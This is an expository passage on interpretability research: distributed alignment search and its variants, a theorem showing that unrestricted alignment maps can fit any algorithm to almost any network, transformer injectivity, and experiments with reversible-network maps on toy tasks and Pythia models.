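A layer with 4,096 units offers thousands of possible intervention sizes, and plain DAS needs a separate run for each. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size part of the training. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each rotated coordinate a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two inputs:

$$y_i' = (1 - m_i)\,y_i^{\text{base}} + m_i\,y_i^{\text{source}}$$

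Coordinates inside a learned boundary have weights near 1, and those outside have weights near 0. The boundary starts blurred so that gradient descent can move it, and it sharpens during training. For the final test, every weight is exactly 0 or 1, so the intervention is an ordinary swap again.

They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount fell inside the range and "no" otherwise. For a range of \$1.30 to \$8.55, the answer is yes for \$3.50 and no for \$9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

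| Algorithm | Inner variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

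The first two algorithms are compatible. "Left boundary" is the two-variable algorithm with the second check moved into the final step, so a network that implements the two-variable algorithm also implements "Left boundary". The other two algorithms improve on a random rotation by only about 0.1, while the boundary checks improve on it by at least 0.36. Without the random-rotation baselines, a score of 0.72 would look good.

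Each figure is the best result across seven layers and a range of token positions, with 20,000 examples for training and 1,000 others for testing. In successful runs, a variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions, roughly 200 to 400 coordinates. By the formula above, that is between 0.8 and 1.5 million free numbers, far more than the number of training examples.

Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps carried over to prompts that differed from the training data. They trained one map on prompts that all used the range \$5.49–\$8.49 and tested it on \$2.51–\$5.51. IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences preceded the prompt and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no, close to the original 0.86 for the two-boundary algorithm.

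They also ran the method on the first layer of an untrained model of the same size. IIA ranged from 0 to 69% depending on the token, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The untrained model's map dropped to 0% on every transfer test. These tests therefore separate the trained model from the untrained one far more sharply than the IIA scores of 90% and 69% do.

### Other ways to search

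Boundless DAS still requires a separate run for each layer and token position. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the choice of position with a hypernetwork, here a separate transformer that produces the settings for an intervention on the model being studied. It finds the tokens where the model represents a concept, such as a person's birth year, and constructs the features to swap there. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating concepts within hidden states.

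A transformer that chooses both the place and the content of a swap might add information that the model never had. *HyperDAS* raises this concern about powerful interpretability methods in general and describes design decisions meant to reduce the risk.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) finds where a variable is held without using gradient descent. It swaps each variable in the algorithm over many input pairs and records how the output changes. It then does the same for each candidate site in the network, which may be a neuron, a block of neurons or a whole layer. A variable and the site that holds it should have similar effects, so the method matches variables to sites with optimal transport, a technique for pairing two collections. Here it chooses the pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between effects.

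The result is a table of weights linking variables to sites. The method then uses a separate set of calibration pairs to choose how many of the top sites to use and how strongly to push them towards the source's values. In a large network, it can first find the right layer and then look for smaller sites inside it. It can also stop at the layer and let DAS learn the rotation, so that DAS doesn't have to search every layer.

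| Task | Method | Mean IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit numbers | PLOT | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | DAS guided by PLOT | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
| | DAS | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions (Gemma-2-2B) | PLOT | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | DAS guided by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| | DAS | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

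The first row is surprising because PLOT used individual neurons without rotation in that experiment, while the neuron-aligned searches of 2023 reached only 0.60 and 0.73 on the same task. But the brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons in one layer, while PLOT can combine any neurons from all three layers. PLOT can also adjust the strength of the change, so its interventions are not always exact swaps. Chang and colleagues also trained their own networks, on 100 fixed objects instead of an endless supply of random vectors. Even so, the poor neuron scores of 2023 may partly reflect how few groups of neurons the researchers tried.

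Raw neurons did worse on the harder tasks. For binary addition, where the variables were the carried digits, PLOT reached at most 0.792 with them. The 0.936 in the table comes from using principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. This also rotates the hidden states, but the rotation is computed from the hidden states alone, without the algorithm's answers.

### An application to addition in Llama

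Researchers now routinely use DAS to locate computations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving around the circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

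DAS was trained separately for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month, and likewise for the variables in problems about weekdays, hours and plain sums. For example, if the starting month from "six months after October" is swapped into "two months after April", the model should answer December. Each training run learned only the $k$ directions to swap, with $k$ up to 8 or 16, instead of a full rotation.

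In layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, the results changed abruptly across the layer's MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. These are the held-out IIA scores just before and just after it:

| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
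| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points after the MLP. This suggests that the block takes in the two inputs and outputs their combination.

The held-out test is less demanding than it looks because Feucht and colleagues held out pairs of prompts rather than individual prompts. DAS used only the roughly 70 weekday prompts, out of 98, that the model answered correctly, so the 3,584 training pairs would have included practically every prompt in the 512 test pairs. Each 8-dimensional map also had about nine times as many free parameters as there were training pairs.

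A further experiment, which did not depend on the trained pairings, swapped the result from a month question into a plain sum, using the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks separately. Swapping in the result from "six months after August" made the model output 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. If the model had already worked out "February", the swap should have pushed it towards a month or the number 2. Across all the month questions, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September, produced different numbers.

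The reverse swap also worked, turning 6 + 8 into February. Weekdays fit less well because the numbers came out shifted by four. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to know how the model assigns numbers to the days.

They then identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that write into the subspace DAS had found for the result of plain addition. Setting those 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero left it at 86%. Zeroing neurons involves neither a swap nor the learned rotation, so a map that had merely fitted its labels would probably not have led to those neurons.

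## Why can an unrestricted map fit any algorithm to almost any network?

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, although the definition behind it allows any invertible function of the hidden state. A researcher who is free to choose any such function can build a map by hand for a small network under which every interchange intervention succeeds, but the map itself then performs the algorithm's computation.

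### What the theorem covers

In Theorem 1, Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of any neural network, provided the two satisfy five assumptions.

An abstraction is *distributed* if the algorithm's variables may lie in new coordinates, as in DAS. Each layer gets its own alignment map, with as many new coordinates as the layer has units. The map has to be a bijection, meaning that no two hidden states have the same coordinates and every possible list of coordinates belongs to some hidden state. This lets a researcher convert the result of any swap back into a hidden state. The map needn't be linear or continuous, and nobody has to be able to compute it, but it can't move information between layers or relabel the network's inputs or outputs. The algorithm's answer must match the answer the network considers most probable.

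An abstraction is *input-restricted* if it only has to hold for interchange interventions, whose values come from runs on real inputs. Those runs may include swaps in earlier layers. The theorem is about this kind of abstraction, which is also what experiments test. When the abstraction holds, every swap succeeds and the IIA is 1, whichever input pairs the researcher draws.

The five assumptions, in plain words, are:

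1. **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. **No collisions.** At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states. Mathematicians call such a function injective.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state from which the remaining layers produce it, without a tie.
4. **Enough room.** Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in layers whose order agrees with the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
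5. **A correct network.** The network solves the task on every input.

None of these is about how the network arrives at its answers. Geiger and colleagues explain that, by their own definition of implementation, the theorem means that if nothing constrains the translation, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions.

### A map built by hand

The AND network from earlier takes inputs $a$ and $b$ and outputs True when the sum of its two hidden units exceeds 1.8. The algorithm we want to fit copies $a$ into an inner variable $V$, then outputs True if $V$ and $b$ are both 1.

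Number the four inputs from 1 to 4 and let the map give input $i$ the new coordinates $(u_i, w_i) = (i, i)$:

| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden state | Sum | Output | New coordinates $(u, w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | False | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | False | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True | (4, 4) |

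Other numbers would also work, as long as no two inputs share a value of $u$ or a value of $w$. The coordinate $u$ is assigned to $V$, so a swap takes $u_j$ from the source input $j$, keeps $w_i$ from the base input $i$, and produces the point $(u_j, w_i)$. In four of the 16 ordered pairs of source and base, the two inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct answer. The other 12 pairs produce mixed points such as (3, 2), which match none of the four natural hidden states.

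Nothing yet determines which hidden state the inverse map assigns to each mixed point, so we can choose. The point (3, 2) has its $u$ from (1, 0) and its $w$ from (0, 1). In the algorithm, $V$ becomes 1 and $b$ is 1, so the answer should be True. We therefore send (3, 2) to a hidden state whose sum exceeds 1.8, such as (2, 1). The points (3, 4) and (4, 2) should also give True, so we can send them to (3, 1) and (4, 1). The remaining nine should give False, so we can send them to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on down to (−9, 0), whose sums are well below 1.8.

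All sixteen hidden states are different, so the map is still one-to-one. We can pair off the remaining points in the plane in any way, because no swap reaches them. Every swap now succeeds, so the IIA is 1.

Now keep the network and change the algorithm. Let the inner variable $X$ be "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1", or $a$ XOR $b$, and let the output be True if $a$ is 1 and $X$ is False. This is a roundabout way to compute AND, but it gives the right answer on all four inputs. We assign $u$ to $X$ and leave the coordinates of the four inputs alone. Only six of the mixed points need a different answer from before:

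| Source | Base | Mixed point | Answer if $u$ holds $V$ | Answer if $u$ holds $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | True | False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | True | False |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | True | False |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | False | True |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | False | True |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | False | True |

The other six need False under both algorithms. If we exchange the destinations of the top three points with those of the bottom three, all 16 swaps succeed for the XOR algorithm as well, without any change to the network.

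No linear map could have done this. In this network the hidden state is a linear function of the input, so under a linear map the effect of a swap on the sum depends linearly on the difference between source and base. The base (1, 1) has a sum of 1.88. With this base, the XOR algorithm requires False when the source is (0, 1) or (1, 0), so each of these swaps must lower the sum by at least 0.08. The difference between (0, 0) and the base equals the differences for those two sources added together, so a swap from (0, 0) must lower the sum by at least 0.16. The network then outputs False, but the algorithm requires True.

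### The map as a lookup table

In the example, $u$ identifies the source and $w$ identifies the base. Together they index a table, and each entry is a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The coordinate assigned to $V$ is supposed to hold $a$, but it identifies the whole input, including $b$. To fill in the table, we had to run the algorithm on all 12 mixed pairs ourselves.

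With $n$ inputs and one inner variable, the table has $n^2$ entries, one for each pair of source and base. The network already fixes the $n$ entries whose source and base are the same input, which leaves $n^2 - n$ free. That is 12 for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. The table grows much faster if a layer holds several variables, each with its own source. The three-shape version of hierarchical equality, with its two inner variables, has 531,360 free entries.

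The entries could even be chosen by coin toss instead of by an algorithm. There are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 ways to assign True or False to the 12 mixed points, and some map fits each of them. So a researcher who may use any bijection can conclude from a perfect score only that this network computes AND, not how it does so.

The lookup map differs visibly from the 20-degree rotation that separates $a$ from $b$ in the same network. Under the rotation, moving $a$ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), which the network produces without intervention on input (1, 1). All 16 swaps under the rotation end at one of the four natural hidden states. Under the lookup map, none of the 12 mixed points can correspond to a natural hidden state, because the map already pairs those four states with (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and a bijection can't pair a state with two points.

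Sutter and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their construction, so the mixed points always map to hidden states that no input produces. The later layers' behaviour on these states may not reflect what they normally do.

Requiring the map to be continuous would not rule out the lookup map when the set of inputs is finite. In two or more dimensions, a smooth, invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, though it may have to bend the space severely.

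### The proof for any number of layers

The four-input example contains the whole argument for cases where all the inner variables belong to one layer and there are finitely many inputs. The general proof must also handle infinitely many inputs and variables in several layers, where a swap in one layer changes the hidden states that reach the next. Sutter and colleagues use induction, building the map for one layer at a time, starting from the input.

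They begin by fixing which coordinate belongs to which variable. The assumption of enough room guarantees a layout in which every variable comes in a later layer than the variables it depends on. They then show that three things remain true at each layer, whatever swaps took place earlier:

- The coordinate assigned to a variable in this layer determines that variable's correct value.
- The unassigned coordinates determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.
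- Running the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer.

At the input layer, no swap has happened yet. The last condition holds there because the network solves the task, and the other two conditions follow immediately.

If a layer holds no variables, its map can simply leave the hidden state as it is. The layer loses no information about earlier variables, because it keeps different hidden states different. A layer that holds variables takes more work:

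1. **List the hidden states that can arrive.** These are the natural hidden states and those that result from swaps in earlier layers. The inputs are countable and each swap involves finitely many of them, so the list is countable too.
2. **Give each listed hidden state its own number in every new coordinate.** There are more real numbers than any list can hold, so the numbers can't run out. The no-collision assumption ensures that any one coordinate now identifies the values of all earlier variables, from which the values of this layer's variables follow.
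3. **List the mixed points.** Swaps in this layer create them by combining coordinates from different hidden states, and there are again only countably many. The assigned coordinates give the values of this layer's variables. An unassigned coordinate gives the earlier ones, which is why each layer needs one. The algorithm's answer follows from all these values.
4. **Choose a destination for each mixed point.** Some hidden state produces the required answer, by the assumption of reachable outputs. A small enough movement away from it doesn't change the answer, because the network is continuous and the answer wins without a tie. There is therefore a small ball of hidden states that all produce the same answer. The ball contains uncountably many points, and the lists use up only countably many, so an unused destination always remains.
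5. **Extend the map to the rest of the space.** Removing a countable set of points from the space leaves equally many points whichever set one removes, so some bijection between the leftovers exists.

In the last step, Sutter and colleagues leave every other hidden state in place unless its position is already taken, in which case their short routine finds a free one. With infinitely many points, the routine might never stop, but the counting argument in step 5 still shows that a bijection exists.

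The difference between countable and uncountable input sets matters most in step 4. With uncountably many inputs, the natural hidden states might fill the entire region that produces a certain answer, leaving no room there for the mixed points. Step 2 would still work, because there are exactly as many real numbers as there are lists of 16 real numbers.

### When a network discards information

The most important assumption is that there are no collisions, because even an unrestricted map can fail without it. The hand-built hierarchical equality network has collisions because its first hidden layer depends only on the difference between the items in each pair. For example, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both give the hidden state (0, 0, 0, 0).

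Suppose someone claims this layer holds a copy of item 1. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, the algorithm's answer stays True if item 1 comes from (0, 0, 0, 0), and becomes False if it comes from (1, 1, 0, 0). The layer's activations are the same for both sources, so the network gives the same answer after both swaps, and at least one swap must fail whatever map is used.

Transformer language models don't seem to allow this kind of refutation, at least in exact arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues prove that if a transformer's initial weights come from continuous random distributions, then with probability 1 no two inputs produce the same state at any layer. They prove this separately for the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and for the attention and MLP blocks, each of which adds its output to the incoming state.

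Suppose two different states $h$ and $h'$ enter an MLP block. If the block's output is the same for both, the sums still differ because $h$ and $h'$ do. If the outputs differ, the vectors $z$ and $z'$ that enter the block's last weight matrix must differ in some entry $i$. A collision would then require one weight $w$ in that matrix to satisfy

$$w = \frac{h'_1 - h_1 + c}{z_i - z'_i}$$

where $h_1$ and $h'_1$ are the first entries of the incoming states and $c$ collects the terms with the other weights. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting one exact value. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, and countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero together.

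That proof covers untrained transformers and takes the hidden state to be the whole layer, with a vector for every token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extend the result to trained models and to the last token's vector alone. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. They construct one, for example by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ.

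Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't push the weights into the set where collisions happen. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten the region to zero volume, except on a set of weights that itself has zero volume. So the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

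They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at a single layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the hidden state. If the hidden states identify the prompt, they can serve as the index of a lookup table.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues requires a limit on prompt length, exact real numbers, and smooth activation functions, such as GELU but not ReLU. Collisions can occur if the network is quantised, meaning its numbers are stored at low precision, or if two tokens have identical embeddings.

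The induction in Theorem 1 requires distinct inputs to have distinct hidden states. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the hidden states that a swap creates must also stay distinct in later layers, even though no input produces them.

Injectivity can also hold by a very small margin. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) therefore treats the separation between hidden states as a measure of how invertible a model is in practice. The small ReLU networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality illustrate the problem. No theorem protects these networks, yet 1.28 million random inputs produced no collisions, and neither did nine repetitions with other random seeds. The table gives the smallest distances found, averaged over the ten seeds:

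| | Any two inputs | Inputs with different correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.024 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.032 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.089 |

The networks place inputs with the same answer very close together and inputs with different answers well apart. Inputs that share an answer can still be told apart, but a map that relies on this has to magnify differences of a few ten-thousandths.

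### The other assumptions

The theorem assumes countably many possible inputs, which is true of text and digital images. A vocabulary is finite, so one can list all strings by length, and a digital image has finitely many pixels with finitely many possible values. Hierarchical equality with vectors of real numbers has uncountably many possible inputs, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to this task, one of the main ones in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. This matters little in practice because an actual test uses a finite sample.

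Computers also store hidden states with finite precision, so the number of possible states is finite rather than uncountable, but it is still large enough. A million inputs and one inner variable give about $10^{12}$ mixed points, or roughly $2^{40}$, while 512 activations stored at 16 bits each have up to $2^{8192}$ possible combinations.

The assumption of reachable outputs can fail because of the softmax bottleneck. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final hidden vector and the token's own vector. If these vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, some tokens may never get the highest score. Take a one-dimensional hidden state $h$ and three tokens with vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$. The middle token scores lower than one of the others whenever $h$ isn't zero, and all three tie when $h$ is zero. Sutter and colleagues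 cite Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), who found that such tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice.

Most tests avoid the problem. If the network correctly answers some input with a certain token, then at every layer, its hidden states on that input produce that token. Barring ties, only answers that the algorithm gives after a swap but never on an ordinary input need a separate check.

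Some algorithms compute the right function but need more room than the network has. A chain of ten inner variables, each computed from the one before, needs at least ten hidden layers. A layer of 16 units can't hold 16 variables, since one coordinate must stay free. But large language models have room for most algorithms anyone would propose as an explanation.

Finally, the network has to solve the task, because a swap between an input and itself changes nothing, and no map can repair a wrong answer there. But such pairs make up only a small part of the test. Suppose a network answers a share $p$ of $n$ inputs correctly, and the other assumptions hold. The lookup map still succeeds on all $n^2 - n$ mixed pairs, and the swaps of an input with itself succeed for $pn$ inputs. Over all pairs,

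$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{n^2 - n + pn}{n^2} = 1 - \frac{1-p}{n}$$

A network that gets half of 1,000 inputs wrong can therefore reach an IIA of 0.9995. The exact theorem applies only to a correct network, but an incorrect one can still score almost perfectly, which helps explain the results on language models with random weights.

### Learning, new inputs and limited maps

Theorem 1 proves that a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from a limited number of examples. Building the map would require knowing every hidden state in advance, the algorithm's answer for every mixed point, and which unused hidden states make the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

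The construction also has no bearing on generalisation. Adding one input to a table for $n$ inputs creates $2n$ new mixed points, and the old entries don't constrain where they should go. A learned map that works on inputs outside its training data must rely on some regularity that the proof doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues found such maps in several experiments but leave the reason as an open problem.

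Even a very simple map can match an algorithm to a network on one set of inputs and fail on others. A LessWrong post about a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability describes a causal model with two inputs whose output depends only on the first. If the two inputs are always equal, an abstraction that attributes the output to the second input agrees with the model under every intervention considered. On the new input (1, 0), the abstraction predicts 0, while the model outputs 1. The map uses no lookup table, so limiting its complexity wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

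The theorem also doesn't apply when the map must come from a limited class, such as rotations or neural networks of a fixed size. A class of maps with a million weights, each stored at 16 bits, contains at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different maps. Fitting every pattern of True and False on $n^2 - n$ mixed points takes at least $2^{n^2-n}$ maps, so the class can't fit every pattern once $n$ exceeds 4,000.

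However, the pattern an algorithm requires is much more regular than a random one. In the XOR example, the answer depends only on $X$ for the source and $a$ for the base. A map that can compute those two values from the hidden states doesn't have to store the table entry by entry, so it may need far fewer parameters than this count suggests.

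## Can such maps be learned in practice?

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps by gradient descent for small feed-forward networks and language models, then tested the maps on new swaps. Their most flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA in most experiments, even on language models with random weights. The maps failed in two cases, which help explain how they succeed in the others.

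### Three kinds of map

The simplest kind is the identity map, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so each variable has to be represented by a group of whole neurons. Sutter and colleagues built these groups greedily. At each step they added one neuron to every variable's group, picking the neurons that reduced the loss most, until the groups reached a maximum size.

Their linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS.

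Their non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a design that Gomez and colleagues published in 2017. In the standard version, each layer splits its input into two halves, $p$ and $q$, and computes

$$p' = p + F(q), \qquad q' = q + G(p')$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

$$q = q' - G(p'), \qquad p = p' - F(q)$$

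Suppose $F$ squares its input and $G$ takes the absolute value. Neither function can be inverted, because both discard the sign of their input. The layer turns (1, 2) into (5, 7), and the reverse pass recovers the input by computing 7 − 5 = 2 and then 5 − 4 = 1. It does this by computing the same $F$ and $G$ again and subtracting the results, not by inverting them. The layer is therefore invertible whatever functions $F$ and $G$ compute.

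Unlike a rotation, a stack of RevNet layers can bend the space and stretch parts of it. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible, so Sutter and colleagues could use these settings to vary its complexity. If $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer, a ten-layer RevNet with a hidden size of 16 has about 5,600 parameters. DAS needs only 64 for an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-unit layer.

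### Hierarchical equality

The first experiments repeated the 2023 tests of DAS on a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Each of the four items was a random vector of four numbers, and the trained network was right on more than 99% of new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. Each pair of items matched half the time, so a patch that does nothing would score 50%.

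The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm with two inner variables ($B_1$ and $B_2$) and for the one with only $B_1$. In the experiments by Geiger and colleagues, it fell one layer earlier. This may be because the two teams number the layers differently. Sutter and colleagues define a hidden state as the values before the ReLU, so their first layer is still a linear function of the input.

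Either way, the natural reading of the fall is that the network has combined the two relations by that point. But with a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The linear maps had seemed to show where the network holds the variables, but the non-linear maps showed almost no difference between layers.

A toy example shows how a map can recover variables that a network has already combined. Suppose a late hidden state is $(c, t)$. The first number, $c$, is 1 if the answer is True and −1 if it is False. The second, $t$, is a small leftover value, 0.01 if the first pair matched and −0.01 if it did not. The remaining layers use only the sign of $c$.

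To change $B_1$ from True to False, a swap has to lower $c$ from 1 to −1 if $B_2$ is True, and raise it from −1 to 1 if $B_2$ is False. No linear map can do both, because when the source has the same $c$ as the base, the two differ only in $t$, and by the same amount whether $B_2$ is True or False. A linear map would move $c$ in the same direction both times.

A non-linear map can use $t$ as one coordinate and $c \times \mathrm{sign}(t)$ as the other. The second coordinate is 1 when $B_2$ is True and −1 when it is False, so the map has separated the two relations again. After $t$ is swapped, converting back multiplies the new sign of $t$ by the old value for $B_2$, which always gives the correct $c$. This multiplication compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, so the map does the comparison and the network's remaining layers only read off the result.

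Sutter and colleagues also varied the map's complexity. With one-layer RevNets on the trained network, IIA increased as the hidden size and the intervention size grew. On an untrained network, the most complex map they tried exceeded 80% IIA in the first layer (best of five random seeds). Simpler maps came to match it as the network's training progressed. In untrained networks, maps were easier to find for later layers than for earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern for linear maps after training.

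### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues avoid this problem by training networks to use a particular algorithm and then testing for a different one.

The task has three pairs of items. Let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ say whether each pair matches. The answer is True if $E_1$ and $E_2$ are both true, or if $E_2$ and $E_3$ are both true. Two algorithms compute this:

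- And-Or-And works out "$E_1$ and $E_2$" and "$E_2$ and $E_3$", then checks whether either is true.
- And-Or works out $E_2$ and "$E_1$ or $E_3$", then checks whether both are true.

In networks trained on the task in the ordinary way, linear maps gave And-Or the higher score, while And-Or-And scored close to 50% in the later layers. With ten-layer RevNets as the maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer. In untrained networks, non-linear maps often gave scores above 80%.

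Next, they trained networks to hold one algorithm's variables in the second layer, by including interchange interventions in the training itself. They then froze each network and searched it for both algorithms. These are the approximate scores in the second layer:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | Perfect | 0.75 |
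| And-Or-And | RevNet | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 0.65 | Perfect |
| And-Or | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |

The simple maps picked out the algorithm that the network had been trained to use, and the RevNets could not tell the two apart.

And-Or-And gives both of its inner variables the value False for an input where only the first pair matches and for one where no pair matches. Under And-Or, moving a True value of $E_2$ into the first input should change the answer to True, but moving it into the second should leave the answer False. If the layer held only And-Or-And's two variables, the two inputs would have the same hidden state, so no map could get both swaps right. To score near-perfectly for And-Or, a RevNet must therefore use traces of the input that And-Or-And doesn't need.

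### Indirect objects in language models

The language-model experiments use indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana".

The full sentence mentions the names in the order ABAB if the first person introduced (A) is the giver, and ABBA if the second (B) is. The algorithm has one inner variable, the name order, and outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. When the base is the sentence about the mango and the source has the order ABAB, the swap should change the answer to "Kristi", because it combines the base's names with the source's order. Only the two names count as possible outputs, so guessing is right about half the time.

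Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, intervened in the middle layer, and assigned half of its coordinates to the variable. Each map was either an orthogonal matrix or a RevNet with a hidden size of 64, trained for two passes over a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with untrained models of all four sizes. Sutter and colleagues report 100% IIA for randomly initialised models. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models may saturate late in training, so that their hidden states all point in similar directions, making the relevant information hard for a map to extract.

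They also followed the 410M model through training. It starts to get the answers right at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during the 410M model's training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% only when training is complete |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% as training advances |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
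| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including before training |

The dip may come from a stage when the model predicts words mainly by how common they are. If its output hardly depends on the context, changing the hidden state has little effect.

An experimenter who used only the eight-layer map could not tell from IIA whether or when the model learned the task. The linear scores are more informative. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis but cannot formally justify the inference. But linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

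Training the maps took some care. For the two smaller models, it converged only with 64-bit precision and a higher learning rate. On the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Training lasted about 7,800 steps (two passes in batches of 256), so a run stopped three-quarters of the way through would have looked like a failure. In a repeat with five other training runs of the 410M model, one model never learned the task, and another learned it but got a poor IIA even with a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained that map badly. All the Pythia experiments together took only about 30 hours on one A100 GPU.

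### Where the flexible maps failed

For one hierarchical equality algorithm, whose inner variable is a copy of the first item, IIA on the trained network stayed at about 50% whether the alignment map was the identity, a linear map or a ten-layer RevNet.

Sutter and colleagues checked whether the RevNet fitted its training data. IIA on the training swaps never exceeded 0.55 when there were 1.28 million of them, but it exceeded 0.99 when there were only 1,000. They conclude that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity to fit such a complex function on the full set. The first item is also hard to extract because the trained network's hidden states are very close together.

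The parameter count fits this explanation, since about 5,600 adjustable numbers can plausibly memorise 1,000 True/False answers but not 1.28 million. This also implies that the same RevNets did not reach near-perfect scores on $B_1$ and $B_2$ by memorising, because they had just as many training swaps there and did well on new ones. They must have found a regularity that is missing for the first-item algorithm.

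In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for both equality-relation algorithms, both three-pair algorithms and the indirect object task. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is accurate only for the first-item algorithm.

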